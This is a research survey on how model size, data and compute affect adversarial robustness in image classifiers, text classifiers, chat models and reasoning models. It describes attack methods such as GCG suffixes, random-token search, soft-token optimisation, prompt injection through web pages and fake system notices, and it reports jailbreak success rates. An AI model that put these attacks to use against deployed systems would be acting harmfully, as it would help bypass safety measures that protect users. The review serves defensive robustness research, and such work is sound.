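Under this formula, ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or 1.023, so a classifier at 60% would reach 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times as much compute, and the electricity bill would grow almost in proportion. The published exponent has only one significant digit, so the true gain could be 50% larger or smaller.

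The best classifier from Debenedetti and colleagues reached 60.14%. The record run of Bartoldson and colleagues scored over 13 points higher with perhaps a few dozen times the compute of Debenedetti's largest run, so the formula cannot be a general limit. The main difference is probably data. Bartoldson's record run used 300 million distinct images, while Debenedetti's runs used about one million, and much of their extra compute went into repeating the same images or attacking them for more steps. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves noticed that their classifiers gained much more from scale when trained on generated images.

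They also had trouble reproducing a published recipe that had reached 63.58% robust accuracy. Their own version reached 59.92% despite careful checking. By their formula, that gap equals the gain from more than a hundredfold increase in compute. Small differences in training can easily hide an effect of scale, so comparing robust accuracies from different research groups reveals little about how size matters.

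More recent results on CIFAR-10 again point to the importance of data. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers, which cut an image into small patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. A network with a third of the parameters of the earlier record holder reached 71.31%. Training it for three times as long raised this to 72.52%, slightly above the 72.17% that a larger network reached with the original length of training. With five times as much training, the larger network reached 74.97%.

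Replacing most of the training images with generated ones made a much larger difference. When Wu and colleagues trained the smaller network only on the original CIFAR-10 images, its robust accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 73.8% when they used nine generated images for every real one. Both runs had the same length of training and were evaluated with a 40-step attack.

The highest score in the collection that Bunzel published in July 2026 is still 75.28%, from a 2024 WideResNet with the same depth and width as the record classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues. The collection's newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so it could be missing a later record. In the collection, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers are on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary versions of the same or a similar network.

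### ImageNet

ImageNet is a harder test, with over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, used it to study whether deeper networks gain more from adversarial training than from ordinary training. Their attacker could make changes of up to 16/255 but had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label. That is harder than producing any wrong label, so their scores are not comparable with later ones.

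Increasing a network's depth from 152 to 338 layers raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points with ordinary training, but raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points with adversarial training. Robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers. Xie and Yuille took this as a sign that attacked images are harder to learn and need more capacity.

But the training recipe mattered far more than depth. Leaving clean images out of training raised the 152-layer network's robust accuracy from 20.9% to 39.2%. Xie and Yuille traced the loss of robustness from including clean images to layers that rescale signals using averages over a batch of images. Clean and attacked images have different averages, and mixing them disrupted the rescaling. Keeping separate averages for each kind recovered nearly all the lost robustness.

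A gradient attack on images can stop too early to reveal how vulnerable a network is. One adversarially trained network kept 38.1% accuracy against 10 steps of projected gradient descent, but only 2.1% against 2,000 steps.

In 2024, Wang, Li and colleagues scaled adversarial training much further in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They reduced the compute it needs by splitting training into two stages. The long first stage uses small images, at most 112 pixels on a side, and usually a one-step attack. The short second stage uses images 224 pixels on a side and a three-step attack. In one test on a smaller network, shrinking the first-stage images cut compute by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only two points.

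The network trained on collections of up to 1.3 billion images from the web. These images have captions instead of class labels, so the network learned to match each attacked image to its own caption rather than to the other captions in the batch. A separate, fixed network turned the captions into vectors.

Their largest network had about one billion parameters. With a budget of 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 limit, it reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the previous best robust accuracy of 59.6%. The new network took about twelve times as much training compute, and they estimate that the same training without the two stages would have taken about 250 times as much.

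To test which kind of scale was responsible, a series of vision transformers was trained and then attacked with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. The last column shows the scores converted to attack success rates.

| Network | Training images | Training compute (smallest run = 1) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.3 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% | 28.1% |
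| Large | 1.3 million | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% | 26.9% |
| Huge | 1.3 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% | 28.2% |
| Large | 13 million | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% | 26.0% |
| Large | 13 million, longer training | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% | 24.5% |
| Huge | 13 million, longer training | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% | 23.4% |
| Large | 400 million, longer training | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% | 22.7% |
| Huge | 1.3 billion, longest training | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% | 18.1% |

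With 1.3 million images, moving from the base network to the huge one raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points. The gain came from classifying more clean images correctly, and the attack success rate did not fall. With 13 million images, moving from the large network to the huge one reduced the attack success rate by about one point. The large network also improved when it was trained on ten times as many different images for the same amount of training. Model size seems to help mainly when there is enough data.

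Wang and colleagues saw no sign of saturation even in the longest run. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 plateau, because those curves had not flattened within the range of the experiments either. The two results also differ in budget, image size and number of classes, so the 90% figure cannot be applied to ImageNet.

Their largest network also resisted kinds of changes it had not trained on. When the limit applied to the straight-line distance between the original and altered images instead of to each pixel value, the network was 70.4% accurate, about 14 points more than earlier classifiers trained in the same way. When the limit applied to the sum of all the changes, it was 46.7% accurate, about 13 points more than those classifiers.

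### Certified classifiers and the amount of data

The results so far measured robustness with attacks, which might have missed some adversarial examples. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) used certificates instead to measure the effect of data. They built networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues did for text. An image is certified when the correct label's score exceeds every other label's score by more than $\sqrt{2}$ times the allowed distance.

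They trained such networks on parts of CIFAR-10 and made more passes through the smaller sets, so every run used the same compute. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified accuracy. Adding compute without adding data helped much less, and the gains leveled off. On other datasets, certified accuracy stayed near chance when data was very scarce and leveled off as it approached 100%. The trend continued when they added generated images.

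These certificates cover only small changes, up to a straight-line distance of 36/255. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it about twelve times as far. Still, like the attack-based results, this one indicates that data is the main bottleneck.

Prach and Lampert could train these classifiers to label nearly all the training images correctly with a certificate, so network size was not the limit. However, this certified accuracy did not generalize to new images. They suggest that a robust classifier has to ignore the features that are easiest to learn from, and they give an example where ignoring them makes learning almost impossible.

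In the example, an input is a list of numbers, each +1 or −1, followed by one tiny number. An arbitrary lookup table assigns one of two labels to each pattern of +1s and −1s. The tiny number is positive for one label and negative for the other, so an ordinary classifier can always be right by reading its sign. An attacker can set the tiny number to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the table. If the pattern has 16 numbers, the table has 65,536 entries, and 1,000 training examples cover at most 1.5% of them. The classifier must guess the rest, so its robust accuracy is below 51%. A perfectly robust classifier still exists, because an attacker limited to small changes cannot turn +1 into −1.

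CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this problem. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, which left only about 2% of the variation, and an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy. The 16 strongest directions hold about 72% of the variation, but an ordinary network given only those reached about 43% accuracy. When they removed only the directions between these 16 and the weak ones, ordinary training gave 86% accuracy, while robust accuracy was only 35%. Ordinary classifiers can use faint patterns that a small attack would wipe out, so robust ones have to learn from stronger patterns, which seem to need many more examples.

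This could also explain the results on model size, because a larger network can store more but cannot learn a rule that cannot be inferred from its training images.

### Classifiers without adversarial training

Most image classifiers, like most language models in experiments on scale, have had no adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* is the broadest comparison by size of classifiers without this training, covering 36 models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and 1.2 million to 22 billion training images. In separate fits, the average attack success rate falls by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

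These tests used corruptions and masks, not optimised attacks, so they do not measure how well the same classifiers would withstand an attacker who uses gradients. The study leaves gradient attacks to future work.

The separate figures also overstate the effect of data, because the larger classifiers tended to have more of it. When a single formula includes both, it becomes

$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 137.67 - 0.46 \log_{10} D - 12.53 \log_{10} N$$

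Model size keeps nearly all of its effect, while tenfold more data adds only half a point. Among adversarially trained classifiers, by contrast, data mattered most. One possible explanation is that the two groups of experiments measure different abilities. Another is that the 36 classifiers also differ in design, training method, image quality and other ways, and a formula with two variables cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of size.

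Image quality seems to matter. The most robust of the 36 classifiers, a version of DINOv2 with 1.1 billion parameters, was trained without labels on 142 million carefully selected images. Its average attack success rate was 10.3%. Classifiers of similar size trained on about 155 times as many web images were almost as robust. Within the DINOv2 family, larger versions trained on the same data were more robust, which is cleaner evidence for an effect of size than the fit across all 36 classifiers.

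Results are very different when the attacker can use gradients. Xie and Yuille took a network whose filters had learned only from clean ImageNet images and adjusted its rescaling layers on attacked images. This gave it a slight defence, but its accuracy under a 2,000-step white-box attack at 16/255 was 0%. This test covered one kind of network and did not compare sizes, but it shows how little ordinary training protects against such an attack.

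If larger undefended classifiers also have zero robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budgets, that measure cannot show whether size helps. A large network might still withstand slightly bigger changes to an image than a small network can. To detect this difference, researchers would have to test both networks with much smaller budgets or measure the smallest change that flips each prediction.

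## Text classifiers: the Pythia and Qwen2.5 experiments

Undefended image classifiers can lose all their accuracy under a strong gradient attack, which makes it hard to compare models of different sizes. To avoid this problem in text, Howe and colleagues chose an attack strength for each task that kept success rates away from 0% and 100%, then ran the same attack on language models that varied widely in size. They also trained many of the models on attacked texts and measured how much compute the attacker and the defender each needed.

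### Models, tasks and attacks

The team built its classifiers from two families of language models. Pythia is a set of research models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Qwen2.5, from Alibaba, is more capable, and the versions in the study have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The team replaced each model's last layer, which predicts the next token, with a smaller one that assigns one of two labels. This removes some parameters, so the Pythia classifiers have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion. The team then trained each classifier for three passes over 20,000 labelled examples.

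The experiments used six classification tasks. The table below lists accuracies for the smallest and largest Pythia classifiers, and its last column gives the strength of the main attack on undefended models.

| Task | Question | Clean accuracy, smallest | Clean accuracy, largest | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% | 10 |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% | 10 |
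| PasswordMatch | Are these two passwords the same? | 99.5% | 99.5% | 10 |
| WordLength | Which of these two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% | 2 |
| Helpful | In which conversation is the assistant more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% | 2 |
| Harmless | In which conversation is the assistant more harmless? | 59.4% | 68.8% | 2 |

A seventh task, StrongREJECT, tests chat versions of Qwen2.5 on harmful requests they should refuse. An attack succeeds if the model answers a request it previously refused, with GPT-4o as the judge.

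All three attacks only add tokens after the original text. In PasswordMatch and WordLength, the instructions say to ignore anything after the last word, so the correct answer cannot change. For the other tasks, the team checked a sample of attacked texts by hand.

The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the input and changes one of them at each step, using the gradient to shortlist replacements. RandomToken tries up to 1,280 sets of ten random tokens. BEAST builds a 25-token string one token at a time, keeping the seven best partial strings, and needs no gradient.

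### Results without a defence

On film reviews, GCG's median success rate was near 100% against the smallest Pythia classifier and under 20% against the largest. On spam, larger classifiers were easier to fool over much of the size range, with the 6.7-billion-parameter classifier more vulnerable than one with 124 million. On WordLength, larger classifiers were no more robust than smaller ones, even though they were more accurate on clean examples.

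Helpful and Harmless are weaker tests of robustness. Even the largest Pythia classifier got only 61% of Helpful examples and 69% of Harmless examples right, and guessing would get about 50%. Many of its correct answers therefore probably had small margins, which makes them easy for an attack to flip.

Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and size had no clear effect on Helpful. The differences between sizes were smaller than in Pythia, partly because the largest Qwen2.5 model has only 28 times as many parameters as the smallest, compared with about 1,500 times for Pythia. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's huge training set, much of it written by larger models, also contributes.

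StrongREJECT was the only task with a steady trend in Qwen2.5, with each larger model resisting the attack better. Unlike the classifiers, these chat models had already had safety training, and Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from each example of it. The models are not compared on quite the same requests, because only requests a model refused before the attack count, and the smallest model refused 56% of them while the largest refused 98%.

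Some of the unevenness is due to chance. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier report on the Pythia experiments, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) took copies of the models saved during the last 3% of pretraining and fine-tuned them on the same tasks. The copies were nearly identical, but the resulting classifiers differed quite a lot in robustness. The choice of saved copy or random seed could affect robustness more than doubling the number of parameters, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold. Howe and colleagues suggest that training can reach many solutions that work equally well on clean text, only some of which are robust.

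Each Pythia size also had only one pretraining run. The reversal on Spam might therefore come from an unusually robust model at 124 million parameters, or from an unusually weak one at 6.7 billion. Separating the effect of size from chance would require several pretraining runs at each size.

### Training on attacked texts

The defence alternates between attacking the current classifier and training it on a mix of attacked and clean texts. At most 800 of the 1,000 examples in each training round come from the growing pool of attacked texts. Recent examples and those that are hard for the classifier are more likely to be drawn from the pool. The training attack grows from 8 to 64 steps over the run, because short attacks soon stop causing mistakes.

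On several tasks, this cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought the rate below 5% for every model size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute in total, because each round used more. Large models that started out more robust kept their lead but did not extend it. In 2024, Howe and colleagues had found that attack success rates after 30 rounds levelled off lower for larger models than for smaller ones. They warned that the small models had used much less compute by then and might still catch up.

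Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, put numbers on this trade-off by reanalysing the published data for Pythia models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. The question was how much defence compute $D$, including the search for attacked examples, a classifier with $N$ parameters needs before a 128-step GCG attack succeeds at most 10% of the time. The fitted relationship is

$$D \propto N^{\alpha}$$

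| Task | Exponent $\alpha$ | 95% interval | Extra compute for ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |

On Spam, the number of training examples needed falls as $N^{-0.42}$, so a model ten times larger needs about 38% as many. The defence's compute also falls relative to pretraining compute, from about 0.3% for the smallest model in the analysis to 0.03% for the largest.

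These exponents may be too low, because the training recipe changed with model size. To keep the compute similar, Howe and colleagues ran up to 60 rounds on the smallest models and as few as 5 on the largest. The attack used in training therefore strengthened more slowly for small models, which probably made them appear to need more compute to defend. The four smallest sizes had the same recipe, but the estimate from those alone, 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, is too uncertain to help.

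The text and image defences also differ in how much of the training used attacked examples, which could affect the trends. The CIFAR-10 classifiers behind the image scaling laws were trained on attacked images throughout. The text classifiers were pretrained on hundreds of billions of ordinary tokens, then briefly trained on attacked examples. A larger language model may need fewer of these examples because of what it learned in pretraining, an advantage that an image classifier trained from scratch lacks.

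### When both sides double their compute

Attack success changes much more regularly with attack compute than with model size. For a given model and attack, Howe and colleagues fitted

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a \log_{10}\kappa + b$$

where $\rho$ is the attack success rate, $\kappa$ is the attack compute, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. When $\rho$ is small, it is roughly proportional to $\kappa^a$. If $a$ is 1, for example, doubling the compute turns a success rate of 1% into about 2%. Larger models usually have a smaller $a$, so extra compute gains the attacker less, but there are exceptions. When BEAST attacks spam classifiers, $a$ rises with size.

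To compare the two sides, the team measured how much compute $A$ an attacker needs per input to reach a 2% success rate after the defender has spent $D$ on adversarial training. With both quantities on logarithmic axes, the results for each model lie close to a straight line, which corresponds to

$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

The slope $s$ was below 1 for every model size. Suppose it is 0.5. If the defender doubles $D$, the attacker needs only 1.41 times as much compute to keep a 2% success rate. If the attacker also doubles their compute, the success rate rises. The defender must quadruple $D$ to double the compute the attacker needs. With a slope of 1, the success rate would stay at 2% if both sides doubled their compute.

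Whether attacking or defending takes more compute overall depends on how many inputs are attacked, because the defender trains the model once and the attacker spends compute on every input. A 2% success rate may also be enough for the attacker, since a spammer who runs the attack on 50 emails can expect one to get through.

The slope describes what happens when the defender keeps training the same model. Switching to a larger model also seems to help the defender. On a model ten times larger, each attack step takes about ten times as much compute, but Canale estimates that for Spam, the training needed to hold a 128-step attack to 10% success takes only about four times as much. Howe and colleagues also show in their plots that larger models take more compute to attack for a given amount of defence compute. They suggest that if this continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually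 take more compute than defending it.

That projection assumes that a trend among models of up to 12 billion parameters continues and that the attacker keeps using the same kind of attack. A new search method could reduce the compute an attacker needs at every model size. The slope is also worse for the defender when the attacker uses a method or position that was not used in training.

### Moving the attack string

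During adversarial training, the attack tokens always came at the end of the text. Howe and colleagues then tested the same models with the tokens 90% of the way through, and again with them at the start.

Large Pythia models kept most of their robustness when the adversarial tokens moved to the 90% position. Small ones improved more slowly during training, and some stopped improving. When the tokens came first, the defence did not carry over reliably at any model size. The team ran this last test with only one random seed because it takes much more compute. A computer can reuse its calculations for unchanged text that comes before the tokens, but when the tokens come first, it has to redo nearly everything.

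The models may have learned partly to discount unusual text near the end of the input, which would explain why the defence works at the 90% position and fails at the start. Larger models seem to learn a somewhat more general version of this rule. Task difficulty also matters, since even the smallest Qwen2.5 model kept its robustness at the 90% position on Spam but not on Harmless.

Robustness transferred better to a different search method. Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, and neither large nor small models had a clear advantage. Training against a weak attack gave less protection against a strong one. Training with RandomToken cut GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped large models less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models use simpler rules to detect attacks, so training on texts with odd endings is enough to help them, while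 large models need to train on more sophisticated attacks.

In 2024, Howe and colleagues reported the opposite, that only the larger models gained from RandomToken training. They tested with a ten-step GCG attack, while the later tests used up to 128 steps. In Canale's reanalysis, 128-step attacks on the most robust models trained on RandomToken succeeded 15% to 35% of the time, depending on the task.

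### Fewer adversarial texts, or a harder search?

These results don't show whether larger models have fewer adversarial texts or whether those texts are just harder to find. If they are just harder to find, a better search could remove the larger models' advantage.

The results for undefended models come from very short searches. GCG changes one token per step, so after two steps at least eight of its ten tokens are still the arbitrary ones it started with, and changing all ten takes at least ten steps. On film reviews, ten steps succeed less than 20% of the time against the largest Pythia. Success keeps rising with more steps, so this low rate does not show that most reviews lack an adversarial version. GCG needs more steps to reach a given success rate against larger Pythia models, but a similar number against all sizes of Qwen2.5.

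RandomToken gives a cleaner test, because it draws strings blindly and so cannot be misled by gradients. If a share $p$ of all ten-token strings fools the model on a given text, the chance of success within 1,280 tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^{1280}$$

RandomToken's chance of finding a string that fools the model is 72% if one string in a thousand works and 12% if one in ten thousand does. Against Pythia, its results showed the same uneven trend as GCG's. Larger models did better on some tasks, so strings that fool them are probably rarer on those tasks. Because RandomToken doesn't use gradients, misleading gradients cannot fully explain the trend. There could still be many such strings, since even if only one in a billion of the roughly $10^{47}$ possible strings works, about $10^{38}$ do.

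*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that larger models are harder to fool. It derives, for a simplified linear model, that greater capacity lowers the risk from adversarial inputs. Its experiment on film-review sentences, which the paper describes as a stress test and "not a validation", changes the vectors inside BERT instead of the words. The experiment therefore does not show how many real word sequences would fool a larger model.

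*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on requests they should refuse. It measured the compute an attack needs to succeed on half the requests. For GCG, this was 20 times higher for the largest model than for the smallest. For an attack that uses ready-made prompts and takes less compute, it was only 2.8 times higher. After ten steps, GCG's success rate was 99% on the smallest model and 73% on the largest, while the other attack's was 99% and 94%.

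Much of the 20-fold increase comes from running a model 15 times as large at every step. The 7-billion-parameter model is also still easy to fool with the low-compute attack. But that attack changes the prompt in ways that GCG cannot, since GCG may only add a short string. The 7-billion-parameter model could therefore have fewer weak points than the smaller model within GCG's threat model, and about as many outside it.

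*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger drop. Attacks on three chat models with 0.5, 1 and 20 billion parameters succeeded 62.6%, 39.9% and 4.0% of the time, with GPT-4o as the judge. Tan and colleagues think that a larger model's loss varies in a more complicated way, which makes good attack strings harder to find, but they did not test this directly. The three models also came from different developers and had different training, which can matter a great deal. Ehghaghi and colleagues found GCG success rates from 31% to 100% among four versions of a single 8-billion-parameter model that differed only in their stage of training.

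*Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests models that score the steps of a solution. It tries to raise their scores with an attack that optimises mixtures of tokens and gradually turns them into real ones. The attack raised one model's score from 0.237 to 0.954, but a 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's score rose only from 0.287 to 0.352. The paper attributes some of this resistance to scale. Against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attack did worse than leaving the text alone, lowering the score from 0.658 to 0.437, so that result may reflect a poor search as much as a robust model.

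Tamber and colleagues measured how much a stronger search can raise an attack's success rate. They trained a search engine's text-matching model to resist small typing errors and word swaps. A 128-step search then fooled the model 9% of the time, down from 72% before training. When they ran four times as many steps and tried four times as many candidates at each step, the success rate against the trained model rose to 78%, so most of the apparent protection worked only against the weaker search. If a larger model slows an attack down in the same way, a short test will overstate the model's robustness.

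Tamber and colleagues used the stronger search on three sizes of one family of reward models, which score chatbot answers. The attacker edits a bad answer until it scores higher than a good one, or inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer to raise its score.

| Parameters | Typing errors and word swaps | Gradient-guided token swaps | Swaps proposed by a language model | Inserted sentence |
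|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The mid-sized model resisted the three editing attacks best, and the largest was about as vulnerable as the smallest. Three models are too few to rule out a trend, but these results don't show the advantage that larger models have against some shorter attacks.

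Two other studies found no reliable benefit from size, though both have weaknesses. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) compared seven chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models tended to be safer, but the rank correlation between size and attack success (−0.64) was not statistically significant. With only seven models, the correlation would have to be about −0.79 to reach the usual significance threshold, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. One of the seven models also served as the judge of attack success. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated its verdicts against human labels, and a non-expert's preliminary check found much lower rates of harm.

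*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) compares models within the same family after small changes to exam questions. Smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better, and in several runs the largest model lost much more accuracy than the smaller ones. But the attacks were designed to reduce some models' accuracy more than others', so the results do not show how the same models would perform under attacks without that aim. The largest Llama model in the comparison could also process images, so it differed from the smaller ones in more than size.

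## Reasoning models: more thinking time against text and image attacks

Scale also includes inference compute, which reasoning models increase by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can vary how long a model reasons while keeping its parameters and training the same, which allows a cleaner experiment than comparing models of different sizes. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, used this approach to test text and image attacks on OpenAI's o1 models, an early series of reasoning models. They did not adversarially train the models for these tasks.

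### Arithmetic with a message to ignore

In the main experiment on text, the model gets an arithmetic problem, such as 66 × 53, and a block of text between two tags, which it is instructed to ignore. The attacker writes the block and tries to make the model answer with 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven.

One attack fills the block with worked examples that all end in the kind of answer the attacker wants. In a published transcript with 22 such examples, the model first wrote that the pattern suggested 42, then wrote that the examples were inside the block, and finally added 3,000 + 180 + 300 + 18 to get 3,498. The attack succeeded more often with more examples, but for any fixed number, its success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer.

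The success rate of the times-seven attack rose with more reasoning before it fell. The attack also failed when the model reasoned very little, probably because the model did too little work to follow the attacker's pattern. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that a model is not capable enough to do what the attacker wants.

Another attack uses a second language model that writes a message, gets feedback on how the message failed and tries again, up to 25 times. Its messages included fake system notices and a list of the numbers from 1 to 41. Longer reasoning generally helped against this attack too.

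The text attack closest to an image attack uses "soft tokens". The attacker uses the model's gradients to optimise vectors that replace real token embeddings in the input, so the search is continuous. Ordinary users cannot submit such vectors. Without a limit on length, the vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the length of normal embeddings, and several of them were enough to bring the success rate close to 100%, so Zaremba and colleagues also tested vectors no longer than an average embedding. More reasoning helped in nearly all the tasks, though less completely than against real tokens, and enough soft tokens still worked quite well at the longest reasoning they tried. The attack was also weaker than a typical white-box image attack, because the attacker optimised the vectors on one set of problems and then used them on others.

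In a more realistic test, the attacker inserted instructions into a web page that the model used to answer questions. Longer reasoning cut the attacker's success rate to zero in most settings. It made little difference when the rules were vague. An attacking model that could reword harmful requests succeeded within a few tries at every reasoning length, often by removing the harmful intent. Zaremba and colleagues think the automatic grader counted some answers that broke no rule as successful attacks.

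Forty people also attacked o1-preview by hand. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning settings, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest.

These gains are averages over many responses. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of responses with the most reasoning than on typical ones. Very long reasoning often meant that the model was stuck in a loop. An attacker can also try to make the model reason less, which worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview.

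### The image test

For images, Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts pictures, on Attack-Bard, a 2023 set of 200 altered photographs. o1-v had to name the object in each picture. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Attack-Bard's creators had optimised the images on other models to fool Google's Bard, so the test shows whether the attacks transfer to o1-v.

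*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that o1-v mislabelled 46% of the attacked images at first and 39% at the longest reasoning tested, a difference of about 14 images. Such a small drop is surprising, because Zaremba and colleagues had adapted several of the text attacks, but not the images, to the model under attack.

But the text and image scores measure different things. A text attack succeeds only if the model gives the specific wrong answer the attacker wants, so most arithmetic errors do not count. In the image test, every wrong label counts, even if the model would have made the same mistake without an attack. Longer reasoning also made o1-v more accurate on the original photographs, so some of the seven-point gain may be unrelated to resisting attacks.

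The model also had an advantage in the text tasks, because the instructions marked where the attacker's words were and it could solve the problem without reading them. An image attack can change every pixel, so the model has no clean part to rely on. A closer comparison would confine the image attack to a marked corner of the picture, or let the text attacker change the wording of the arithmetic problem.

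These differences probably do not explain the whole gap, since o1-v remained far less accurate on attacked images than on the originals.

### Reasoning about a misread image

McDonald and colleagues propose that extra inference compute helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. Most text attacks consist of familiar words, so the model can still read them and apply its instructions. A perturbed image may produce internal vectors unlike any from training, in which case the model starts reasoning from a wrong description of the image.

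McDonald and colleagues illustrate this with an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model (a language model that also takes images), described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming. They gave only this description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, which chose the label "seashore" at both low and high reasoning effort. An adversarially trained version of LLaVA described the photograph as a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude answered "redshank" at low effort and "American coot" at high effort. Across the full set of images, more reasoning did not help Claude when the descriptions came from the ordinary LLaVA. However, Claude had only the descriptions, whereas a reasoning model given the image could look at it again.

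Such models may not make much use of that ability. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped the image partway through a model's reasoning. After the swap, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking was 88.8% accurate when it kept none of its earlier reasoning and 34.1% when it kept all of it. No attacker perturbed these images, but the result suggests that a long chain of reasoning can perpetuate an early misreading. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) similarly concludes that vision "does not reliably benefit from extended inference alone".

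### Three levels of image robustness

To test their hypothesis, McDonald and colleagues compared three versions of LLaVA-1.5. The ordinary version had no adversarial training. FARE used an image encoder, the part that turns pictures into vectors, that had been briefly trained on attacked images with an attack budget of 2/255. Delta2 had much more adversarial training, with a budget of 8/255 both when its encoder learned from web images and when the full model learned to follow instructions. In one question-answering test under attack, the three models scored 0%, 23% and 61%, respectively.

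On Attack-Bard, each model either gave a label directly or described the image first. McDonald and colleagues ran the same comparison on two much larger models that had no known adversarial training. The last two columns below show accuracy on attacked images divided by accuracy on the originals.

| Model | Originals: direct | Originals: with reasoning | Attacked: direct | Attacked: with reasoning | Accuracy kept: direct | Accuracy kept: with reasoning |
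|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% | 55% | 54% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% | 91% | 92% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% | 100% | 101% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% | 23% | 27% |

The LLaVA models chose from 30 labels and the two large models from 1,000, so the two groups are not directly comparable. But the large models gained at most five points on attacked images, so size alone does not seem to make reasoning useful on them.

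McDonald and colleagues slightly overstate their conclusion that reasoning helps on attacked images only after adversarial training. They base it on the fact that only the adversarially trained models, FARE and Delta2, had gains that passed their threshold for statistical significance. But the ordinary LLaVA gained 6.5 points, compared with 9.5 for FARE and 11.0 for Delta2, and its gain would have passed the more common 5% threshold. They also did not test whether the gains differed from one another, and the three-point difference between LLaVA and FARE is only six images in this dataset.

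Reasoning also barely changed the share of accuracy retained under attack. Delta2 lost no accuracy to the attack even when it answered without reasoning, so reasoning improved its object recognition rather than its resistance to the attack. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that adversarial training lets a model keep the ordinary benefits of reasoning on attacked images.

### Smaller budgets and a sturdier encoder

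A white-box experiment measured resistance more directly, by counting the steps an attacker needed to succeed. The attacker used projected gradient descent to make the model give a wrong one-word answer about an object, for example that a football is a cube. The defence was a sentence in the prompt, such as "A round soccer ball sits in the grass", with an instruction to trust the text if it conflicted with the image. Repeating the sentence gave the model more text to process, which increased inference compute. The table gives the average number of steps over 12 cases.

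| Model | Training budget | 16/255 attack: no sentence | 16/255 attack: five copies | 64/255 attack: no sentence | 64/255 attack: five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | 8/255 | No success in 100 | No success in 100 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

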